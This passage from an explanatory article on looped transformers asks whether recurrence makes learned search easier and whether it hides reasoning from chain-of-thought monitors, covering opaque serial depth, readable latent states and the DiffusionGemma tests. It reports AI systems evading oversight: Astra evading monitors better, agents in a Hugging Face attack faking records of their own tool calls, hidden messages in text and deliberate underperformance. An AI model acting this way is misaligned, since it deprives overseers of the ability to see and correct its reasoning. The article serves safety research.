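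A harder version gave mixed results. On a cycle of 32 nodes, the untied network did not get past the first hop in any of three runs. The looped network learned six hops in one run but did no better than the untied network in the other two. The comparison is also confounded because only the looped network received a signal for the loop number, and only it started training with some of its weights at zero.

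The untied network could also learn the task when Sesodia and colleagues added a training signal at three intermediate layers. It solved the task in two of five runs at the original learning rate, advancing through the hops gradually, much as the looped network did.

### Longer chains than in training

If a network has learned one reusable step, it should be able to apply that step more times than it did in training. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* by training transformers from scratch to answer questions about chains of facts without writing out their intermediate reasoning.

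In experiments, looped transformers managed two kinds of generalization that ordinary transformers struggled with. The first is combining facts that the network never combined in training. For example, it might have learned who wrote a book and where that writer was born, but never had to name the birthplace of the book's author. The second is following longer chains of facts than any in training. Looped transformers handled longer chains when they ran for more loops, but overthinking limited how far they could go.

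Chen found that the benefit of looping depends on the task. Ordinary transformers could barely handle the longer graph problems that his looped model solved. But on nested logic and on relationships described in text, ordinary transformers with 4 to 6.4 times as many parameters did slightly better than the looped one. Chen also built part of the algorithm into the graph task by allowing each node to attend only to itself and its neighbours. The model had to learn what to pass along each edge, but not that information should travel along edges.

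A loop lets a network repeat a procedure, but the training task and loop budget help determine which procedure it learns. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure how the number of loops a network needs grows with the input's length. The number can stay constant, grow logarithmically or grow linearly, and each pattern points to a different mechanism. They conclude that training pressure determines which pattern appears, "not … recurrence per se".

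Together these results support the second premise for small networks on tasks that consist of one repeated step.

### Reasoning and memory in a language model

Saunshi and colleagues tested whether the advantage carries over to ordinary text by training language models on 250 billion tokens. Their standard model had 24 layers and a billion parameters, while the looped models had fewer layers but the same effective depth. In the table, lower perplexity is better, and the other columns give average scores in per cent. The last column covers chains of assignments such as "p = 3, q = 8, r = q, what is r?"

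| Layers × loops | Perplexity | Recalling facts | Questions on a passage | Maths word problems | Assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 × 2 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 6 × 4 | 8.42 | 8.2 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| 4 × 6 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 6 × 1 | 9.25 | 4.0 | 19.3 | 17.7 | 24.1 |

A model that looped six layers four times closed 58% of the gap between a 6-layer and a 24-layer model on recalling facts, and slightly outperformed the 24-layer model on word problems. Every looped model beat the 24-layer model on variable-assignment tasks, despite predicting ordinary text less well.

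Saunshi and colleagues also tested the preference for repetition without reducing the number of parameters. They retrained the 24-layer model with a penalty for differences between successive four-layer blocks. Every layer kept its own weights, but the blocks became nearly identical. The model's perplexity was 7.38, about the same as before, while its score rose from 29.3 to 36.4 on word problems and from 47.5 to 57.2 on assignments.

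This is good evidence that repetition itself helps, since the two models had the same depth and number of parameters. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a penalty one-tenth as strong lowered the score on assignments to 42.5. Saunshi and colleagues leave open why repetition improves reasoning.

The experiment also shows that developers can get much of the benefit of looping in a network without a loop, so any risk from a preference for repeated steps is not limited to looped architectures.

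### Does training prefer short programs?

Another comment on *Inductive biases stick around* questions the premise that training favours compact solutions. "Simple" can mean that a function has a short description or that its output changes smoothly with its input, and a function often has one property without the other. A tall square wave, for example, is easy to describe but not smooth. The case for mesa-optimizers depends on gradient descent favouring short descriptions, but gradient descent may favour smoothness instead. The commenter was less confident that this objection applies to recurrent networks.

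That caution seems right. Tying the weights gives a network a shorter description, even if gradient descent would otherwise have found a longer one, so the premise holds at least partly by construction for looped networks.

According to the same comment, training may find compact procedures that aren't optimizers, even if it favours compact procedures and optimizers are compact. This objection still applies to looped networks, because addition and following a chain of look-ups both fit into a single repeated layer, and neither involves comparing alternatives.

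Search also takes time to run. The AI Alignment Forum post *inner search processes are not compute efficient* argues that this makes training less likely to produce it. Looping reduces the number of weights a search needs, but not the amount of arithmetic. The post allows that search might still do better where there are few regularities to exploit, such as in randomized mazes.

The maze networks show how hard it is to be sure that a task has no shortcut. Their training mazes were random, yet filling dead ends was enough to solve them, without comparing routes. This is direct evidence against the premise that the compact procedure training finds will be a search, even in a setting that seems to favour one.

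### A procedure can repeat without evaluating anything

The hop-following networks are an even clearer example of a loop carrying out a fixed procedure without making a choice. Sesodia and colleagues asked a two-layer network, looped 16 times, for the node 12 hops ahead on a cycle of 16 nodes. The network followed all 12 forward hops, although the same node was only four hops away in the other direction. A network that compared the lengths of the two routes would have taken the shorter one. Training didn't reward shorter routes, so this isn't a failure.

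Convergence can also look like optimization from the outside, because an observer can always find some quantity that falls as a state approaches a fixed point, such as its distance from that point. But the network may not compute that quantity or use it to choose between options. HRM's state can settle on a wrong Sudoku answer as well as on the right one, which suggests that settling on an answer is a different process from evaluating it.

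Stability also matters in practice because training methods such as the progressive loss reward a network for settling on the right answer. A procedure that converges on that answer does well even without evaluating alternatives, while a search that kept exploring after finding it could do worse.

### Look-ahead in a network without loops

The strongest contrary evidence comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. The network is an ordinary transformer that treats each square as a token and suggests a move in a single forward pass, without the separate search that the full engine uses.

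They found three kinds of evidence that the network looks ahead:

- Changing the latent state at squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the output.
- Some attention heads moved information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones.
- A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where Leela found a single best line of play.

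Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered several lines of play. How much it did this varied greatly from position to position.

Cruz also found that the network used similar internal mechanisms for moves at different distances in the future. This may mean that an ordinary network can learn several copies of one step, or that it avoids some of the copying because a transformer applies the same weights to every square. Either way, the network looked ahead without a loop.

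It is less certain how much this look-ahead controls the network's play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors (roughly, habits from training) can override look-ahead in a chess network.

A Sokoban network without recurrence also formed plans that researchers could decode, and transformers with distinct layers learned to fit the examples in their prompts step by step. Together with the Leela results, these findings show that looping isn't necessary for internal search or optimization. They leave open whether looping makes a difference, because Jenner and Cruz studied a finished network and did not compare it with a looped one trained in the same way.

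### What two loops can add

The argument from reuse is weakest for the language models that companies have released or announced. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its layers twice. If one round of search took four layers, the two passes could fit 14 rounds. The model would have to learn seven separate copies of the search step, compared with 14 for an ordinary 56-layer stack and one for a four-layer block run 14 times.

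Looping a block only twice may not be enough. Among the hop-following networks, a 16-layer block looped twice failed in all five runs, while an eight-layer block looped four times solved the task. Sesodia and colleagues tested the two-loop network at only one learning rate, so it might have worked at a different rate. Saunshi and colleagues' 12-layer model did improve on word problems with a second loop, but better reasoning is not evidence that the model learned to search.

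A large language model reuses its weights far more times when it writes a chain of thought than when it runs its middle layers twice. Reinforcement learning on long, varied tasks also fits Hubinger and colleagues' conditions for mesa-optimization better than looping does. If such a model became a mesa-optimizer, its training tasks would be a more likely cause than the extra pass.

### The cases compared

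The table applies the four kinds of evidence for internal search to the cases, and adds the hop-following networks and Leela for comparison. The third column is the hardest to judge. Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast.

| Case | More loops help, especially on harder inputs | Readable candidates | Evaluation of candidates | Edits change the output |
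|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer | Yes, on some tasks | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Maze networks | Yes | Partly: squares still on a possible route | No: keeps both of two routes | Usually not: the network recovers |
| Sokoban agent | More loops help, but link with difficulty is mixed | Yes | Partly: stronger routes suppress weaker ones | Yes |
| Regression transformers | Yes | One estimate, with no rivals | Implicit: an error for each example | Not tested, but weights match the algorithm |
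| HRM and TRM | Yes on Sudoku, little elsewhere | Yes, one answer at a time | Only in the halting head | Yes, in HRM |
| Huginn | Yes, up to a limit | The answer, with no rivals found | None found | Yes |
| Ouro, GLM-5.4, Inkling 2 Mini | Yes, up to a limit, where tested | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hop-following networks | Longer walks use more loops | Intermediate nodes, with no rivals | None, and none needed | Yes |
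| Leela, without loops | Not applicable | Yes | Partly: several lines of play | Yes |

Extra loops help in almost every case where researchers could test them, but evidence that a network evaluates candidates is rare. The clearest examples of networks considering rival candidates come from Sokoban and chess, where a bad move can have serious consequences and the best move depends on what follows. Only one of those two networks loops, so the type of task seems to explain where this evidence appears better than the architecture does.

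### Which claim survives

Good evidence supports, within limits, the claim that looping makes iterative algorithms easier to learn. Looped networks learned multi-step procedures with fewer parameters and at a wider range of learning rates, and the procedures often worked on problems longer than those in training. The clearest results come from small networks on tasks that repeat the same kind of step. Results from Saunshi and colleagues' language models suggest that looping has a similar but weaker advantage on ordinary text.

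Looping may make search easier to learn, but this has not been shown. Search is an iterative algorithm, so it should benefit from reusing the same layers when a task requires search and no simpler procedure works as well. The recurrent Sokoban agent did solve more levels than the version without recurrence, but that may be because it could also carry its plan from move to move. A fairer test would train looped and ordinary networks of equal depth to find the shortest of several routes. Researchers could then check how often each type learned to compare route lengths, and whether editing a stored length changed the network's choice.

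None of the cases shows that looping makes a network more likely to pursue a goal of its own. The regression networks minimize an error that depends on the prompt, and the Sokoban agent's objective closely follows its reward. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a mismatch between the learned and intended goals arises when training doesn't distinguish them, as happened with the maze networks. Tying weights doesn't add or remove that ambiguity. But if a looped network did learn to search for the wrong thing, extra loops could make its search more effective, as extra thinking time does for the Sokoban agent.

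## Does looping make a model's reasoning harder to see?

People would have a better chance of stopping a looped language model that had learned to search for the wrong thing if they could see it searching. The easiest place to look is the chain of thought. In their 2025 paper on monitorability, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues gave a structural reason to expect an ordinary transformer's chain of thought to be informative. During a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A late layer's result can get back to the early layers only as a written token, so reasoning that needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform in one pass has to go through the text.

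The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing. A 100-layer model would have to write down its progress several times before it finished the plan, and a monitor could read what it wrote. A model that looped those 100 layers ten times could finish the plan without writing anything.

The argument covers only long reasoning, and it doesn't guarantee that the text is honest. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that a transformer could in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text. It also cites tests in which models that needed a chain of thought for a task struggled to do the task without alerting a monitor. Those tests are from 2025, before Astra, which OpenAI found was better at evading monitors than its predecessor.

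### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument quantitative by defining a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation it can do between one readable point and the next. They break the model down into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and count the operations along the longest path. Counting layers would give only a rough measure, because "layer" has no fixed meaning and an attention layer involves more steps than multiplying by a table of weights.

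Operations that can happen at the same time count once. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps, because the computer can add four pairs, then two pairs, then one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by four weights at once, then applies a non-linear function, which takes 2 steps.
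- The second layer multiplies, adds up four products in two rounds and applies the function again, which takes 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds up four products, which takes 3 steps.

The network's depth is therefore 9. Strictly, a network's depth is the lowest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. The size limit excludes circuits that just look up answers in an enormous table. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 family, they range from 4,490 for the smallest model, which has 26 layers, to 11,662 for the largest, which has 62.

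Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, use a variant called NLS depth. For an ordinary transformer it is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ w⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where w is the length of the latent vectors, n is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. Their method allows a wider range of basic operations, so it gives lower counts. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, the formula gives about 2,000, less than half the DeepMind figure. Depths are therefore only comparable when the same method produced them.

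### What counts as a readable step

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Written text counts because models learn from human writing to use words roughly as people use them. For other intermediate states, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether researchers can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone, or asking what training optimized the state to do.

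Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that a company could apply before training a model, so they rely on how the step came about. A step counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- It can contain only tokens whose meaning comes from that material.
- The developers have not turned the tokens into a code for some other kind of data.
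- Training does not pass gradients back through it.

The two groups agree on most cases, but not all:

| What the model passes on | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Readable | Readable |
| Chain of thought after heavy reinforcement learning | Possibly less readable | Readable |
| A weighted blend of several tokens | Readable | Not readable |
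| Latent vectors trained only to be useful | Probably not readable | Not readable |

Under the Redwood rule, a chain of thought counts as readable even when reinforcement learning has made it unintelligible. Training a model to pack several written steps into one forward pass also doesn't raise its NLS depth. A model can therefore become harder to monitor while its NLS depth stays the same, so Sheffield and colleagues want companies to track monitorability as well.

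### Sixty layers or 660

A model with 20 ordinary layers and a 20-layer block that loops has an effective depth of 20 + 20 × 2 = 60 layers with two loops, and 20 + 20 × 32 = 660 with 32 loops. If the latent vectors have 4,096 numbers and the text has 131,072 tokens, the Redwood formula gives 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82 operations per layer.

| Use of the model | Layers in sequence | Approximate NLS depth |
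|---|---|---|
| 1 loop | 40 | 3,280 |
| 2 loops | 60 | 4,920 |
| 10 loops | 220 | 18,040 |
| 32 loops | 660 | 54,120 |
| 1 loop, with 1,000 steps of latent thought | 40,000 | 3,280,000 |

According to Sheffield and colleagues, no openly released model that reasons in text had an NLS depth above 17,000 when they wrote. The example model is well within that range with two loops and outside it with ten. But the loop count alone can be misleading. Huginn's 32 loops make it only 132 layers deep, which is not far from the depth of a large ordinary model.

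### Depth that grows with the text

The last row of the table describes a different kind of recurrence. A looped transformer turns its computation back into text with every new token. Later tokens can also read the latent vectors of earlier ones through attention, but normally only vectors from the same stage of the computation. A path through those vectors can lead to later tokens or later stages, but never back to an earlier stage, so it can't be much longer than one forward pass.

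Coconut, a method from Meta, removes this limit by using the final latent vector as the next input instead of a word. Each latent step adds the depth of another forward pass, so 1,000 steps multiply the depth by 1,000. Full-bandwidth transformers, a 2026 design, can similarly carry latent information through an entire context window. Sheffield and colleagues consider such designs especially concerning. They rate the increase in depth from looped transformers as moderate or very large, depending on the number of loops.

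Carrying a latent state across tokens lengthens the longest path much less when each layer passes its state only to the same layer at the next token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the path's length is then about the number of layers plus the number of tokens, rather than their product. With 40 layers and 1,000 tokens, the longest path has about 1,040 steps, compared with 40,000 for latent thought.

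A memory-saving shortcut can give a looped transformer the more worrying kind of path. While writing, Ouro can keep just the last loop's attention data with little loss of accuracy. In its first loop on a new token, the model then reads vectors that have already been through four loops at the previous token. This lengthens the longest opaque path in the 24-layer model by up to three loops, or 72 layers, for every token written. Ouro wasn't trained to use this path, which may therefore not carry much information, but a model trained with the shortcut could learn to use the path for reasoning.

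### Is a loop worse than more layers?

Arike (2026), in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, agrees with those who say that effective depth matters much more than recurrence itself, which many of Astra's critics treated as a danger. On this view, a 32-layer model looped twice should be no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model. Arike guesses that it might be slightly easier, since tied weights restrict what the model can compute. If he is right, people who accepted deeper ordinary models over the years have no special reason to object to the same depth from a loop.

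The argument holds for the longest possible computation, but two models of equal depth may not use that depth equally well. Looped models store fewer weights, which makes them worse at text prediction than ordinary models of the same depth. But small looped networks learned to follow chains of steps more easily than untied networks of equal depth. A looped model could therefore do more of this kind of reasoning without writing it down than an ordinary model of the same depth, even though it would be useful for a monitor to see.

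Doubling a model's depth may be a large change, even though it is a familiar kind. Sheffield and colleagues found that openly released models have not become much deeper in recent years. Developers have mostly made reasoning longer by having models write more. A loop that doubles a model's depth would therefore match years of growth in the depth of ordinary transformers.

### A loop count that can be raised

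A developer might be able to make a looped model ten times as deep by changing one setting, whereas deepening an ordinary model that much requires building and training a new one. Ryan Greenblatt responded to Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth by asking whether the model has a "dial" that is set low for now. He also asked whether a small amount of fine-tuning would let it use many more loops, and whether the architecture makes depth unusually easy to increase in future models. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research was among those who worried that Astra would start a race towards more recurrent models.

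Arike accepts the equal-depth argument but is still more concerned about looped models, because a developer can save compute by doing most of the training at a low loop count and raising the count later. He considers a looped transformer with a depth of 10,000 operations much more likely than an ordinary transformer of that depth, provided that so many loops turn out to be useful.

In published models, extra loops often seem to stop helping early. Ouro got worse after four loops and Huginn gained little after 16, although the research version of Inkling 2 Mini kept improving on a logic test well past the loop counts used in training. The extra computation also limits how many loops are practical. In the 40-layer example, ten loops take 5.5 times as much computation per token as one loop, and Astral Codex Ten notes that on a fixed budget this leaves less for written reasoning. But a company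 might gladly pay for the extra computation on its most valuable tasks.

Publishing a model's current depth therefore doesn't fully address Greenblatt's concern. Sheffield and colleagues would also like to know the greatest depth at which the model can readily run and still perform well. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies also report depth for internal models, including prototypes, that are at least as good as the best public models from six months earlier. Outside evaluators would verify the reports, possibly without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims.

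### How low a limit would have to be

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Arike quotes, doubts that most depth limits are useful. He asked experts in circuit complexity about the argument, and the consensus was that a limit has to be very low to be useful. He called a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". Arike takes him to mean hundreds of layers.

The path-finding procedure doubles its reach with every loop, so 21 loops are enough for a path of a million edges. A moderate limit on loops may therefore allow a lot of reasoning. When a problem splits into parts that the model can work on at the same time, a short computation can replace a very long chain of written steps.

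Other problems don't seem to split this way. One is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices with uncertain outcomes, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can solve it in general. This is some reason to expect a shallow model to struggle with extensive planning in one forward pass. But the result concerns how depth must grow as problems get larger, and it doesn't identify any particular plan that needs more than 100 layers.

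Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, once proposed a far more generous limit. He would say a model relies mainly on text unless information can pass through more than 100,000 serial operations without being turned into words. He counts about 400 operations for GPT-3, which has 96 layers, so his limit corresponds to roughly 24,000 layers. The 660-layer model in the example would be far below that. We can't tell from theory where between Irving's position and Roger's the danger begins, so it has to be measured.

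### From layers to tasks

The most direct measurement is the length of the tasks models can do without a chain of thought. A June study, summarized by Redwood Research, found that this time horizon had doubled roughly every year. Arike, who worked on the research, reports that in openly released models the horizon also doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. If that relation held generally, a model with twice as many layers could do tasks about six times as long.

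Arike cautions that the experiments had several confounders and that the researchers are not very confident in the number. He also expects extra loops to help less than extra layers do, and Thinking Machines Lab's experiment supports this. If the research version of Inkling 2 Mini has the same layout as the released model, going from one loop to three doubled its effective depth from 24 to 48 layers. Its time horizon grew 2.3-fold, which is much less than sixfold but still more than a typical year of progress.

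These figures can't be reliably extrapolated to very high loop counts. By the 1.3-fold rule, going from 40 layers to 660 would lengthen the time horizon about 1,600 times, which is implausible, and the rule comes from models whose depths differed far less.

A longer time horizon matters for oversight only if it helps a model evade monitors. Joey Yudelson roughly estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent tries to complete a harmful side task unnoticed. By this estimate, evasion improves much more slowly with added layers than the time horizon does, but both estimates are based on ordinary layers rather than loops.

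The July attack on Hugging Face made Arike think that evasion might take less hidden reasoning than he had assumed. The agents in that incident faked records of their own tool calls, the commands they send to other software. An agent that does this well only needs to use its latent states to work out how to fool the monitor, and can then do the rest of its thinking in places the monitor doesn't check. Arike doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough to devise a reliable way to fool the monitor, but thinks that 10 or 20 times might be.

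Looping can also make a model harder to monitor even when the model isn't trying to evade monitoring. The looped model in Z.ai's controlled test wrote shorter chains of thought, and Astra's monitorability fell mostly because it wrote less. A shorter chain of thought leaves out more of the reasoning steps, even if everything in it is true.

### Teaching the loop to use words

Monitors could make up for the missing text if they could read the latent states, and tied weights should make those states easier to read. A looped block takes its own output as input, so its states must keep a similar format from one loop to the next, whereas each layer of an ordinary network can use its own format. But the similarity was limited in Huginn, where researchers needed different decoders for different loops and mostly found the answer, not the steps leading to it.

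Developers could instead train the states to be readable. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, do this with a method called LOTUS:

1. They insert 150 blank positions between a question and its answer, in six blocks of 25, one block for each reasoning step.
2. The language model loops over all the positions at once, and the starting vectors enter again on every loop.
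3. After the last loop, training compares each position with a written solution. The vector at the fourth position of the second block, for example, should decode to the fourth token of the second step.
4. The model writes its answer using the vectors at these positions.

The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model this way with six loops. It solved 70.0% of the GSM8K word problems, compared with 71.5% when it wrote out its steps. Its reasoning took less than half as long. Without the training on written steps, it solved 63.3%, so making the states readable also made the model more accurate.

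When Fan and colleagues decoded the states, the top-ranked token matched the written solution 70.9% of the time, and one of the top five matched it 85.8% of the time. The states also gave some weight to valid steps missing from that solution. This is a much clearer trace than anyone has found in Huginn. However, LOTUS needs a worked solution for every training problem, while Huginn learned from ordinary text. Nearly all GSM8K solutions have at most six steps, and many tasks that people would want to monitor have no standard solution.

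### DiffusionGemma as a test case

Researchers at Google DeepMind have run a broader test of transparency on DiffusionGemma, a relative of the looped language models. DiffusionGemma writes text in blocks of 256 tokens. It fills a block with random tokens, then applies the same network up to 48 times to revise all of them. Each step passes the current text and a vector for each position to the next, so part of the model's state is latent.

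*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model's opaque serial depth depends heavily on whether the states between its steps count as readable. The depth is 608,016 if they don't, which is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on, but only 1.1 times if they do. The larger figure assumes all 48 steps, while the model usually takes 12 to 16.

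To find out which figure is more realistic, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the latent vectors. Each vector is a blend of token vectors, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. They kept the weights of tokens with a probability above 3% and replaced the other weights with a uniform value. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85% of the tokens whose weights were kept either matched a token that eventually appeared at or near that position or had a similar meaning to one.

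DiffusionGemma also scored about as well as Gemma 4 on the monitorability tests that OpenAI later used for Astra, although its chains of thought were shorter. The answers in these tests covered many blocks, so the model had to carry its reasoning from one block to the next as finished text. Its reasoning within one block could be less visible than the scores suggest.

Some individual examples were less reassuring. The researchers asked for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told the model to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. The model sometimes put the 3 in first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it. A monitor that read only the finished text would not see the digit the model had used.

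Even a monitor with access to every step might not understand how the model got from one to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". Both drafts are readable, but neither shows why the answer changed. A written chain of thought often does include the reason for such a change, because it imitates how people write out their reasoning.

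The results for DiffusionGemma may not carry over to Huginn or Ouro. DiffusionGemma turns each latent vector into a blend of word vectors before the next step, which keeps its state close to language. A looped model could include a similar restriction, though this might reduce its performance. Engels and colleagues also warn that extensive reinforcement learning could make the states of future models less readable.

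### Why a readable state may not be a faithful one

A decoded state is faithful if it shows the reasoning that produced the answer. Suppose a LOTUS model has to find the price of three boxes of four cakes, at $2 per cake, and its states decode to "3 × 4 = 12" and "12 × 2 = 24". The model might have calculated the price that way, or it might have found 24 another way and produced states that decode to these steps because training rewarded it for matching the written solution.

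LOTUS generates its answer from the full vectors, which contain far more information than the tokens people decode from them. The decoded steps are a side output that the model never takes as input, so the calculation could go ahead without them. A written chain of thought can also be unfaithful, but a long calculation in an ordinary transformer has to pass through it.

Researchers can test for faithfulness by changing the state. When they edited the Sokoban agent's plan, its moves changed to match, so the agent was using the plan they had decoded. Researchers can also remove everything except the readable part, as in DiffusionGemma, to test whether the model needs the rest. That model's benchmark scores held up, but an average score could miss rare cases where the removed information matters. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that calling such states readable risks mistaking deceptive reasoning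 for harmless reasoning.

Training can also weaken the link between words and their meaning. Sheffield and colleagues describe a system that translates its latent state into a long passage of text, then back again to continue the computation. If training rewards the system only for recovering the state exactly, the text may become a code that no longer has its ordinary meaning. Under their rule, such text counts as unreadable even if it looks fluent. LOTUS's latent positions would also count as unreadable, since gradients pass back through them.

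Another approach is to test whether a model can hide its reasoning, regardless of what its internal states seem to contain. Redwood Research proposes giving a model an ordinary task together with a harmful side task, and measuring how often it completes the side task before a monitor catches it. Testers would first ask the model to avoid detection, then optimize the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to evade the monitor better. Fine-tuning is important because a model might deliberately do badly when it is only prompted. Testers could repeat the experiment on a looped model at several loop counts to see whether extra loops make concealment easier.
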